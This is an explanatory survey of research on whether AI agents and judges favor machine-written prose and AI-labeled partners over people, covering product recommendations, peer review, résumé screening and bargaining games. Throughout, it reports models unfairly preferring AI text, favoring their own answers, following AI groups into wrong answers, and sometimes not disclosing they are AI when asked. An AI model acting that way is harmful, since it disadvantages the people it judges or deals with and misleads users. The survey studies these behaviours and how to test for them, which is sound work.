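Žatuchin also applied the same test to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one that a model had written. The own-model term there was much larger, at +0.148. But a passage written by a model tends to repeat what that model already treats as true, so the model may have favored its own passage for the content rather than the style.

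Anyone who repeats this analysis should treat each combination of writer and chooser, or cell, as one observation. When Žatuchin treated each choice as a separate observation, self-preference misleadingly appeared highly significant, because the cells varied about four times as much as random sampling would predict. Collecting more choices per cell doesn't remove that extra variation. By his estimate, a test with five models and 200 choices per cell would detect a five-point self-preference 66% of the time. Raising the number of choices to 3,000 per cell would increase this to 85%, and using ten models with 200 choices per cell would increase it to 92%.

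### Evidence from newer models

The published test used only models from 2024 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published an exact rerun on models from 2025 or 2026, but several related experiments have used newer models, and most of these experiments showed a similar preference.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025, later updated with 2026 models) compared 100 human-written conference submissions with AI-written papers on the same topics. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all favored the AI papers. GPT-5.5 scored the AI paper higher in 47% of the pairs and the human paper higher in 19%. The two papers in each pair did not contain the same facts, and the AI papers reported results that a model had predicted without running the experiments.

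Another part of the study comes closer to a paired-choice test. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. With 40% of the text rewritten, the average review score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10. The simulation accepted papers that scored at least 6, so a gain this size could get some otherwise rejected papers accepted.

The preference also appears when models score research proposals. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), experts and three AI models wrote one-page plans for the same eight projects. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro scored the AI plans about 0.9 points higher than the human plans on a five-point scale, while human reviewers scored the two groups almost equally. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were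 only eight human plans.

Both AI reviewers ranked ChatGPT's plans first, then DeepSeek's, Claude's and the human ones. Claude ranked its own developer's model last among the AI writers, which fits a preference shared by both reviewers better than self-preference.

The scoring guide may have contributed to the gap because it rewarded detailed tool lists, realistic timelines and attention to risk. According to the AI reviewers, the AI plans tended to have exhaustive tool lists, month-by-month timelines and a standard step for reducing risk. A reviewer that followed the guide literally could score such plans highly even if their contents were generic.

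*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories written by people with 100 written by AI. A model gave the AI stories higher average scores on all 11 measures, while people saw a clear difference on only two. The model gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so the scale's upper limit may have hidden part of the gap.

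In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) found that models did not prefer text written by a model. They used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one short anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in 30 of them. Then 13 models and 556 people judged whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched each style. When the passages had no authorship labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time and the people chose it 55.3% of the time, so the models chose Queneau's version slightly more often than the people did.

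This result may differ from the one for products because the task was different. The models had to match a passage to a style instead of recommending something to buy, and GPT-4's writing was compared with a celebrated author's rather than an ordinary seller's. A preference for machine-written advertisements therefore might not extend to other kinds of writing, so an investigator should test an agent on the kind of offer it handles.

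Records of real decisions can also suggest a preference that isn't there. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences. Reviewers who had used AI help scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. But the AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and a larger share of the AI-assisted papers were weak. Once Sharma and colleagues accounted for paper quality, the apparent favoritism toward AI-assisted papers disappeared.

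The same thing could happen in the copywriter's marketplace. If an agent rates mediocre proposals too highly, and language models write more of those than people do, its shortlists will seem to favor AI proposals. An investigator with only the marketplace's records would need to compare human and AI proposals of similar quality before calling the pattern a bias.

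## Checking whether that preference is a mistake

An agent that picks the machine-written offer nine times in ten isn't biased if that offer is better nine times in ten. To call the preference a bias, an investigator needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the agent, such as people's choices, the votes of other judges, tasks with a known right answer, or the results buyers get afterwards.

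### People as the yardstick

Laurito and colleagues compared the models' choices with people's. They reasoned that if machine prose contains real evidence of quality, people should notice it too. Quality can therefore explain the models' preference only up to the rate at which people pick the AI version, and anything above that rate counts as bias. The comparison also excludes from the measured bias any appeal that machine prose has to both people and models, which Laurito and colleagues call "AI charisma".

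The limit fails if models detect differences in quality that people miss. A person skimming two product descriptions might overlook that one of them never mentions the material, while a model might detect the omission. Part of the gap would then come from models assessing quality more accurately.

The baseline also rests on only six research assistants for each kind of item. The assistants picked GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time, while the models picked them 89% of the time. If each assistant judged the same number of pairs, replacing three of the six with people who always picked the AI version would raise the average only to 68%. For GPT-4's film summaries, the assistants' figure was 58% and the models' was 70%, so replacing two assistants in this way would close the gap. An unlucky choice of assistants could therefore explain the film result but is unlikely to explain the product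 result.

Even a larger group of research assistants would not be a sample of buyers. The assistants could also report no preference, while the models had to recommend one product. An investigator should report these no-preference answers separately, because counting them as votes for the human version would make the models look more biased. For the shoe retailer's agent, the best baseline would come from the staff who used to read the proposals.

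People may have a bias of their own. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six Rwandan clinicians and five AI models rate answers to health workers' questions, some written by other clinicians and the rest by AI models. The human raters favored the human answers with an odds ratio of 2.65, so if an AI answer had an even chance of scoring above some level, a comparable human answer had a 73% chance. When AI raters judged answers from their own model family, the odds ratios ranged from 0.79 to 1.66, which would change an even chance to between 44% and 62%.

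If the research assistants favored human-written text, using them as the baseline would overstate the models' bias. If the human and AI product descriptions were equally good, an impartial judge would pick each half of the time. In that case, 39 points of the 53-point gap for GPT-4's descriptions would come from models favoring AI text, and the other 14 from people favoring human text.

We can't tell from the health study whether this happened. A rater that rated every AI answer above every human one could still show little favoritism toward its own model family, so the AI figures don't measure a general preference for AI text. The clinicians may also have been right to prefer their colleagues' answers. Williams and colleagues note that without an objective standard for correct answers, nobody can tell whether a model that disagrees with people has made a mistake.

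### Does machine prose simply communicate better?

In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal that published the original test, Yu (2025) called the work rigorous but questioned what it had measured. The models were not told who wrote each text, so they may have responded to style rather than authorship. Yu also suspected that some of the human texts were less polished, especially any by amateurs, and suggested adding texts by expert writers.

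Yu's broadest objection was to the word "bias". If training teaches language models to communicate effectively, their preference for machine-written prose may reflect efficiency rather than prejudice. It would then be unclear whether to correct the models or to give more people access to them.

In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that the human texts were real and that experts had typically written the product descriptions and abstracts. Online sellers often hire professionals, and academics put a lot of work into their abstracts. Volunteers write Wikipedia, but many other sites reuse its text. The point about sellers is a generalization and doesn't establish who wrote these 109 product descriptions.

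Kulveit and colleagues replied that they had asked people to judge the same pairs precisely because machine prose might be more effective. Whether prose is effective depends on who reads it. The human assistants' choices show that machine prose isn't generally better for people. It may well be more effective for AI agents, but then people are at a disadvantage whenever an agent controls the deal, which is the risk the study set out to examine.

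They accepted that the models might be reacting to style, through a halo effect in which liking the prose leads to liking the product. They still considered it an error, because the models treat a description's style as evidence that the product is better, and people lose the sale either way.

This argument is stronger for products than for abstracts or the copywriter's proposal, because the style of those texts can be a fair sample of the work on offer. The exchange also leaves open whether agents make fewer mistakes when they read machine prose. If they do, the retailer benefits from the preference even though it hurts the copywriter.

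Research papers offer some evidence on whether style is a good guide to quality. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked which papers posted online from 2023 onward had been published by a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with longer sentences and words were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared for promotional language, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

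An agent that takes complex prose as a sign of good research would therefore misjudge AI-assisted papers, even though it would be right about papers written without AI. But human reviewers decide what is published, and they may mark down prose that sounds machine-written. Kusumegi and colleagues also had to guess from the wording of abstracts which authors had used AI, so they probably missed those who had edited the text heavily.

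### The outcome test

Gary Becker proposed a test that compares how the chosen sellers perform, so the investigator doesn't have to judge their offers. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, explain the test with loans. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be approving only exceptionally safe Black applicants. Likewise, if the people an agent hires do better work than the machines it hires, the agent may be demanding more of people than of machines.

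In an invented example, six AI services and six copywriters apply to an agent, all at the same price. Each has some chance of delivering copy that the client accepts without a rewrite. The agent estimates these chances correctly and hires everyone whose chance meets its minimum, or bar.

| Market | Agent's bar | AI services' chances (%) | Copywriters' chances (%) | AI services hired | Copywriters hired |
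|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for AI, 70% for people | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 5, averaging 70% | 3, averaging 80% |
| B | 60% for both | 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 70 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90 | 3, averaging 63% | 5, averaging 78% |
| C | 50% for AI, 70% for people | 60, 70, 80, 90, 90, 90 | 40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 70 | 6, averaging 80% | 2, averaging 70% |
| D | 60% for both | 60, 60, 60, 70, 70, 70 | 20, 40, 50, 80, 90, 90 | 6, averaging 65% | 3, averaging 87% |

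In market A, the test works. The agent sets a higher bar for people, and the people it hires do better.

In market B, the agent is fair, but the hired copywriters still do better because more of them are excellent. In market C, the agent is biased, but the hired AI services do better because so many of them are strong. The test misleads because the average depends on sellers far above the bar as well as those close to it, a problem economists call inframarginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu et al., 2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this problem produced misleading results.

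Gaebler and Goel propose comparing hiring rates as well. The investigator concludes that the agent is biased against people only if it hires them less often than machines and the people it hires do better. This test correctly identifies the bias in market A and clears the agent in market B, where it hires more people than machines. In market C the two signs conflict, so the investigator can't draw a conclusion.

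Gaebler and Goel prove that when both signs agree, they are correct if the share of people among sellers with the same chance of success only rises or only falls as that chance increases. This condition usually holds when good and bad sellers are about equally hard to tell apart in both groups. It held approximately in data on lending, law students, bail and police searches.

The condition may well fail between people and machines. In market D, the AI services perform much alike, while the copywriters range from poor to excellent. A fair agent hires fewer copywriters, and those it hires do much better, so both signs wrongly indicate bias. An investigator should therefore check how widely each group's results vary before relying on the combined test.

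A difference in price can also justify requiring different success rates. If accepted copy is worth $100, an AI service that charges $20 and succeeds half of the time earns the client a net $30 on average. A copywriter who charges $60 has to succeed 90% of the time to match that. The test should therefore compare the client's net gain, and Gaebler and Goel's general result covers amounts of money.

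The investigator also has to decide what counts as a good outcome. If another AI model grades the finished copy, it may have the same preference that the investigator is testing for, so sales, returns and requests for rewrites are safer measures.

A marketplace operator can avoid inframarginality more directly by giving some randomly chosen jobs to sellers who just missed the shortlist. If the copywriters who just missed it do better work for the money than the AI services that just missed it, the agent is holding people to a higher standard. Some clients would get a slightly worse match, so the operator would have to keep the share of these jobs small or compensate those clients.

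### What quality controls do to self-preference

Researchers who use language models to grade other models' answers have faced a similar problem. A model that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Their studies mostly compare one model's text with another's, so we can't use them to learn how models treat people. But they show how much of an apparent bias can disappear once researchers account for quality.

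Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each model's verdicts with the majority vote of three outside models, which they call gold judgments. Their score is the rate at which a model picks its own answers minus the rate at which the outside judges pick them. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over a Llama model's 52.3% of the time, but the outside judges picked them 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself even though it favored its own answers. The smallest Qwen model overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points, and a mid-sized one by only 2.1.

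Chen and colleagues also had another model rewrite both answers in a single style. In one pair of Llama models, this cut self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the smaller model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the larger, so style seems to have accounted for more than half of the effect. An investigator could do the same with a human-written proposal and a machine-written one. If the preference disappeared, style would be the likely cause, but the investigator would still have to find out whether the style was a fair sign of quality.

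Gold judgments from models are much less useful for detecting bias against people. Chen and colleagues checked theirs against human annotators on 100 examples, and the two agreed on 74, compared with about 54 expected by chance given how often each side favored the stronger model. More seriously, the outside judges may share the preference. All five models in the original paired-choice test preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, so any panel of three would have judged them better, and the measured bias would have been close to zero. AI raters in the health study also agreed with one another more than with the clinicians. A panel for detecting this bias should consist of people who know the work.

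Tasks with a known right answer don't depend on anyone's taste. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies, some of which used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. They looked at cases where a model had answered wrongly and then had to choose between its own answer and a better one. A model that couldn't solve the problem may pick its own answer because it is guessing, not because it is biased, so they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often it picked that one.

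On one multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 46.8%. It gave other models' wrong answers almost as high a probability, so only 7.3 points were self-preference. Across all the experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty. After they corrected for it, about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance, though some models still favored themselves. For open-ended tasks, they also relied on models to decide which answer was better, so those results share the weakness of gold judgments.

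The same control would help in a test of the retailer's agent. Suppose the agent picks a worse machine-written proposal over a better human one in 30 of 100 cases, and a worse human proposal over a better human one in 25 of 100. Then most of its mistakes are ordinary bad judgment, and only the extra 5 in 100 suggest a bias toward machine prose. Even if the task has no single right answer, the investigator can make one proposal plainly worse, for example by having it offer 15 product descriptions instead of 20 for the same price.

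Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked only at pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Two strong models scored answers from 20 others, and a pair counted as equal if its average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model. To account for general tastes, Yang and colleagues subtracted the rate at which the model consistently picked a given answer when neither was its own.

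Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat most strongly favored its own answers, at +31 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at −23. The pairs may have been less equal than the 0.25 limit suggests, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer. Human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases.

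Yang and colleagues' subtraction makes sense for measuring self-preference, but it would make a test for bias against people fail, because it removes any preference for a general style, including the preference for machine style that the test has to detect. A model can therefore show a small or negative self-preference and still have a large bias against human prose. In the original paired-choice data, Žatuchin found no detectable self-preference, yet the models picked AI product descriptions far more often than people did.

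### A taste for predictable text

Familiarity may explain much of the remaining self-preference. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to that model. The standard measure is perplexity, which is low when the text is predictable. A model's own text usually has low perplexity when that same model scores it.

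*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't measure perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to a model) for GPT-4. In most of the open models they tested, though, answers that were more predictable to the judge won more often, whether or not the judge had written them. Several of these models responded to predictability more strongly than people did.

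Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar pattern across families of related models. On average, a judge gave each word or word part a probability of about 50% in text from its own family and 25% in text from other families. Accounting for this difference cut the measured same-family preference by 61%. They caution that familiarity may not be the cause, because what makes a text predictable might also make it good.

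Familiarity could also explain a shared preference for machine prose if models find one another's writing more predictable than people's. But these two studies compared models only with other models, so extending their results to human prose is a guess. If familiarity were the only cause, models should also favor their own text most, and the paired-choice data show little sign of that.

An investigator could test whether predictability explains the preference by measuring how predictable each proposal is to the agent's model, then comparing human and machine proposals that are equally predictable. If the preference disappears, the agent probably favors predictable prose whoever writes it. The copywriter would then lose both to machines and to people who write more conventionally. This would still be a bias unless predictable proposals led to better work.

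Familiarity can't explain every case. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models changed their scores for identical material when its label named a different author.

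## Testing how AI agents treat partners labeled human or AI

An agent's preference for machine-written prose doesn't show how it will treat a partner it knows to be a machine. Suppose the shoe retailer's agent negotiates a fee with two sellers who submit identical proposals, one with a profile labeled "human copywriter" and the other with a profile labeled "AI service". If the agent offers them different terms, the difference can't be due to the prose.

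In a label test, the researcher keeps the offer, rules and stakes fixed and changes only the words that identify the partner as human or AI. Many use games from behavioral economics, which measure the model's choices in dollars or points. The partner usually doesn't exist, so the test measures only the model's response to the label.

### What models offer a human

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other player accepts, each gets the proposed share; if not, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, so a proposer who expected this would keep nearly everything. People usually offer 40% to 50% of the sum.

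In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models act as proposer: GPT-5 mini, Gemma 3, Mistral 7B, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and a small and a large Llama model. The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. In two of the four prompts, the model played for itself against either a person or another AI model. In the other two, it advised a user who faced a person or an AI model. They ran each combination 50 times.

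On average, DeepSeek offered humans 27 percentage points more than it offered AI models. The small Llama offered them 13 points more, and GPT-5 mini and Mistral about 7 points more. The large Llama showed no significant difference, and Gemma offered humans 24 points less. But these averages combine two roles in which the models behaved very differently. The table shows the extra share for a human responder in each role, calculated from the study's regressions.

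| Model | Playing for itself | Advising a user |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +20 | +37 |
| Llama (small) | +33 | +1 |
| Mistral | +15 | +1 |
| GPT-5 mini | +11 | +3 |
| Llama (large) | −22 | +15 |
| Gemma | −8 | −40 |

The retailer's agent spends the retailer's money, so the second column is closer to its situation. In that column, only DeepSeek and the large Llama were much more generous to humans.

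The size of the sum mattered too. When DeepSeek played for itself, it offered a person about half of any sum, but it offered another AI model about 54% of $10 and only 6% of $10,000. A test that used only $10 would have shown a slight preference for the AI model.

A model may offer a human more out of self-interest rather than favoritism, because people often reject low offers. The risk of rejection often came up in the models' explanations, but Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer.

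The models' behavior as responders also casts doubt on favoritism toward people. A model that favored people should offer them more and accept less from them. When the small Llama played for itself, it offered people 33 points more than it offered AI models, but it also required 43 points more from people. It may have applied a norm of fair division to people and a more strategic calculation to machines.

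### Separating generosity from expectations

Researchers can remove the strategic motive by using a dictator game, in which the partner can neither reject the money nor send any back. A larger gift to one partner then can't be a way to avoid rejection.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used this game and a trust game, in which the model starts with $10 and can send some of it to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner may return part of it. They first trained some copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, on invented documents describing people who use AI assistants as mostly wanting to help others, and other copies on invented documents describing them as mostly exploiting others.

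The second group of copies trusted people less. They sent $0.08 to a person who had exploited others in ten past exchanges. They sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, even though the rest of the money still went to the other player. The copies were therefore responding to who controlled the return, and stinginess alone can't explain the $0.08.

Even after ten fair exchanges, these copies sent $7.30 to a partner described as "a person" but $3.70 to one described as a user of AI assistants. The copies trained on text about helpful users sent about $8.60 in both cases. Two agents built on the same model could therefore treat the same label differently because they were later trained on different text.

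A label can also change how a model predicts its partner will play, without making the model favor that partner. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. People typically guess between 22 and 33, while perfectly rational players would all guess zero. A model that guesses lower against AI opponents is predicting that they will reason further ahead.

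The wording of the instructions can reverse a label's effect. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that they were playing with either "another AI agent" or a copy of themselves. In each round, both players could contribute up to 10 points to a shared pot that grew by 60% before they split it. When the instructions told both players to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less to a supposed copy of itself than to another AI agent. When the instructions told both to maximize their own payoff, it contributed 3.0 points more to the supposed copy. Both differences shrank to less than half a point after Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules every round and stopped asking for reasons. An investigator should therefore run a label test with several wordings before drawing a conclusion about an agent.

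### Sharing points between groups

Psychologists have long known that people favor their own group even when the groups are meaningless. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do the same, and whether they favor other agents over humans.

Researchers created 64 agents and randomly divided them into two groups. Each agent then split points between two others by picking one of 13 options. Option 1 was the most generous to the first recipient, and option 13 was the most generous to the second. In one version, option 7 gave both recipients 12 points, while option 4 gave 15 to the first and 9 to the second. When the first recipient belonged to the agent's own group and the second to the other group, the average choice was 4.2. When both recipients belonged to the same group, it was about 6.9, close to an even split.

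In a second condition, Wang and colleagues put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. The favoritism disappeared. The average choice between an agent and a human was 6.7, not significantly different from the choice between two members of the same group. Two other versions, in which favoritism harmed the other group more or less, gave the same result. This restraint depends on the agent believing that its partner is human.

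But the agents could not keep any of the points they gave away. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, shows how much this matters. Agents in arbitrary groups divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other, with or without the option to keep some. Among the twelve OpenAI models that responded strongly to the group label, the median favoritism caused by the label fell from about 6 points to about 2 when the agents could keep points. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points almost evenly in both versions.

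The favoritism that Wang and colleagues found among agents may therefore be much weaker when money is at stake, and some recent models may not show it at all. If an agent doesn't already favor its own group, telling it that the other group is human can't reveal any restraint.

In Chen's experiments, the behavior agents had observed usually mattered more than the label. After a scripted history in which group members treated both groups equally, favoritism was close to zero. On all 15 OpenAI models, agents favored the other group when members of their own group had done so. Even GPT-6 Astra responded strongly to a script in which each group favored its own members. An agent that sees a log of other agents hiring only AI services might copy them, though Chen didn't test groups of humans.

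### Whose answers models follow

Labels can also affect whose advice an agent takes. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 models answered questions after seeing the same wrong answer from seven other participants. With no labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 17.4% when the prompt described the other participants as AI assistants. When the prompt described them as human, the rate was 11.8%, which was not significantly different from the rate without labels.

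The prompt may have encouraged this difference, because it described the other assistants as "AI assistants like you". A meaningless shared label had nearly the same effect. When the model and the other seven were all in "Group Blue", it adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time. The models may therefore have been following their own group more than following machines. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the rate without labels fell to 6.7%, and the AI label no longer made a significant difference.

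Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that language models strongly favored human experts over other language models, but did not favor friends. They gave four models yes-or-no questions along with the unanimous answer of nine experts, nine friends or nine other language models. On reading questions where that answer was wrong, the models followed the experts 36.5% of the time and the other language models 16.0% of the time. They followed the friends about as often as they followed the other language models.

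In a second experiment, models saw one human and one language model disagree. When the disagreement led a model to change its answer, it sided with a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question, but with a human friend only 28% to 40% of the time. Being human was therefore not enough to give a source more weight. We can't tell whether being an expert was enough, because Bajaj and Tiganj did not include a language model labeled as an expert. The copywriter might do better with a profile that lists her experience than with one that says only that she is human.

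### Choosing between an expert and an algorithm

The bargaining and sharing games have no correct choice against which to measure bias. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, addressed this by giving the partners track records. A model saw ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then bet $100 on one of them to get the next prediction right. Each was the better predictor in half of the trials, so an impartial model that read the records correctly would have bet on each equally often.

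Bo and colleagues tested eight models in 2024 and six newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in January 2026. Their regressions imply the following chances that a model would bet on the better predictor.

| Models | When the human is better | When the algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | Over 99% |

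The smaller 2024 models usually bet on the algorithm even when the human had a far better record. This is close to a direct measurement of AI-favoring bias, because the models could see which predictor was better. When Bo and colleagues labeled both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference for either. By 2026 the gap was small and narrowly missed statistical significance. But 90% against 50% is an easy comparison, and a bias could still matter when the records are closer.

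Asking the 2024 models whom they trusted would have given the wrong answer. All eight rated their trust in human experts higher, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. An investigator should therefore observe what an agent chooses instead of asking it whom it trusts.

The label "algorithm" also differs from "AI agent". When Bo and colleagues replaced it with "LLM agent", the 2024 models gave the machine even lower trust ratings, but they tested this wording only in the ratings, not in the bets.

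A model can also favor AI before any seller has made an offer, which a test of how agents treat labeled sellers would not detect. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly ranked AI first when asked to recommend options in several fields. If the manager at the garden-supply firm asks an assistant how to get product descriptions written and the assistant recommends an AI tool, the copywriter never gets to bid.

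### People's bias against AI partners

People respond to these labels too. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two could make a deal and leave out the third. Each player saw the others labeled "Human" or "AI", but all the players were people.

In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned an average of £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players labeled human. They were part of the final deal less often (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%), and they got worse terms when they were included, earning £0.87 compared with £1.00. By the study's estimate, the worse terms accounted for 71% of the gap and exclusion for the other 29%. An audit that only counted how often each kind of partner got a deal would therefore have missed most of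 the gap.

Some participants read that the AI players were acting for a human, but this barely changed the gap, which was £0.15 per round instead of £0.16. If the copywriter sends an AI agent to negotiate with a human client, she may therefore get worse terms than if she negotiated herself, even though she receives the money.

Other experiments suggest that this penalty depends on the situation. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and a computer-controlled player contributed to a shared fund. The group's behavior predicted how much people cooperated, but the fourth player's label did not. Participants saw only anonymous totals, so they couldn't reward or punish a particular player.

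People can also favor AI. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but the advice made no difference to how much they donated. Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they had talked to a human. Investigators running label tests on people should therefore ask them afterward whether they thought their partner was human or AI.

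People's bias against AI partners also matters when an agent takes over from a person. If the retailer's manager used to give human sellers better terms than AI sellers, the copywriter would lose that advantage when an impartial agent replaced the manager. She would be worse off even though the agent had no AI-favoring bias.

### Why label tests and prose tests can disagree

Haverals and Martin ran both kinds of test on the same texts. In the larger of their two experiments, 14 models rewrote Queneau's anecdote in 30 styles, and each model then chose between Queneau's versions and the AI ones.

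| Labels on the two texts | Models chose the AI text |
|---|---|
| None | 54.5% |
| Correct | 39.9% |
| Swapped | 65.7% |

The models slightly preferred AI text to Queneau's when neither was labeled, but correct labels reversed the preference. In the formula for splitting up a lost deal, the unlabeled AI text had an advantage of about 0.2, and correct labels lowered that by about 0.6. Haverals and Martin found the same pattern in a smaller experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so it didn't depend on Queneau's fame.

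A preference for the human label can be a mistake too. One of the styles bans the letter "e". The English translation of Queneau's version follows the rule, but GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled as AI-written and 64% when the labels were swapped. People chose it less often when the labels were swapped. Both results rest on fewer than 40 choices per condition.

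The two tests can disagree because a model may respond to style and to identity separately. A label makes the model draw on what it has learned about people and machines. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for deferring to humans, which could explain why the models didn't resist human majorities. Haverals and Martin suggest that models have absorbed people's prejudice against machine creativity, but neither study tested its explanation.

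The tasks also differ, since the model judges an offer in a prose test and decides how to treat a partner in a bargaining game. The same agent could pick a machine-written proposal over the copywriter's and still, when negotiating, offer her a higher fee than it would offer an AI service.

A prose test best resembles a system that screens text without reliable information about the author, such as one that shortlists proposals, compares product descriptions or searches abstracts. A label test resembles a marketplace that verifies whether each seller is a person and tells the buyer's agent, or a negotiation in which both sides must say whether they are human or AI.

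Many systems may fall in between, because the agent has to guess or ask whether its partner is human or AI. Asking doesn't always work. *RealityTest* (2026) measured how often models disclose that they are AI when asked directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 52%, and the wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. An investigator should therefore find out what the agent sees before choosing a test. If it sees both prose and a label, the investigator can test all four combinations of human or machine prose with a human or AI label.

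A badge verifying both sellers as human would not have helped the copywriter against the rival with the machine-written proposal, because the agent would still have chosen between her prose and the machine's.

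## Finding the cause of lost deals in hiring and agent-run markets

A job applicant can lose out because the screening model prefers AI-written text, because a rival has a better writing tool, or because the employer no longer needs anyone to do the work. In a market where AI agents bargain for both sides, the skill of a person's agent and the speed of its replies matter too. Researchers have run experiments in both settings, but most of these experiments isolate only one or two of the causes.

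### Résumés judged by the model that wrote them

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, ran a paired-choice test on 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models came into wide use. They changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Each of nine models read the rest of a résumé and wrote a new summary, keeping its length within the range of the middle half of the human summaries. The model then saw its own summary and the person's in random order, without the rest of the résumé, and chose between them.

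They report the bias as a gap, the share of pairs in which the model picked its own summary minus the share in which it picked the person's. A gap of 82 points means the model picked its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%. Before any adjustment for quality, eight of the nine models favored their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points.

Xu and colleagues then adjusted for measurable features of the text, such as length, tone, word choice and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The five largest models still had gaps of 67 to 82 points, while two small ones had gaps of 28 and 12. These figures come from the latest revision of the paper. The first version gave 68 to 88 for the major models, and a conference abstract by Xu and colleagues gave 68 to 92.

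Text features are only a rough measure of quality, so the study also used human judges. Eighteen people each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently picked their own summaries even where the judges preferred the human-written one. This is stronger evidence than the regression that the models chose wrongly, but only three people judged each combination of writers.

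The gap also appeared in a more realistic version of the test, in which the models polished the person's summary instead of writing a new one. It was generally smaller but still exceeded 90 points for some models.

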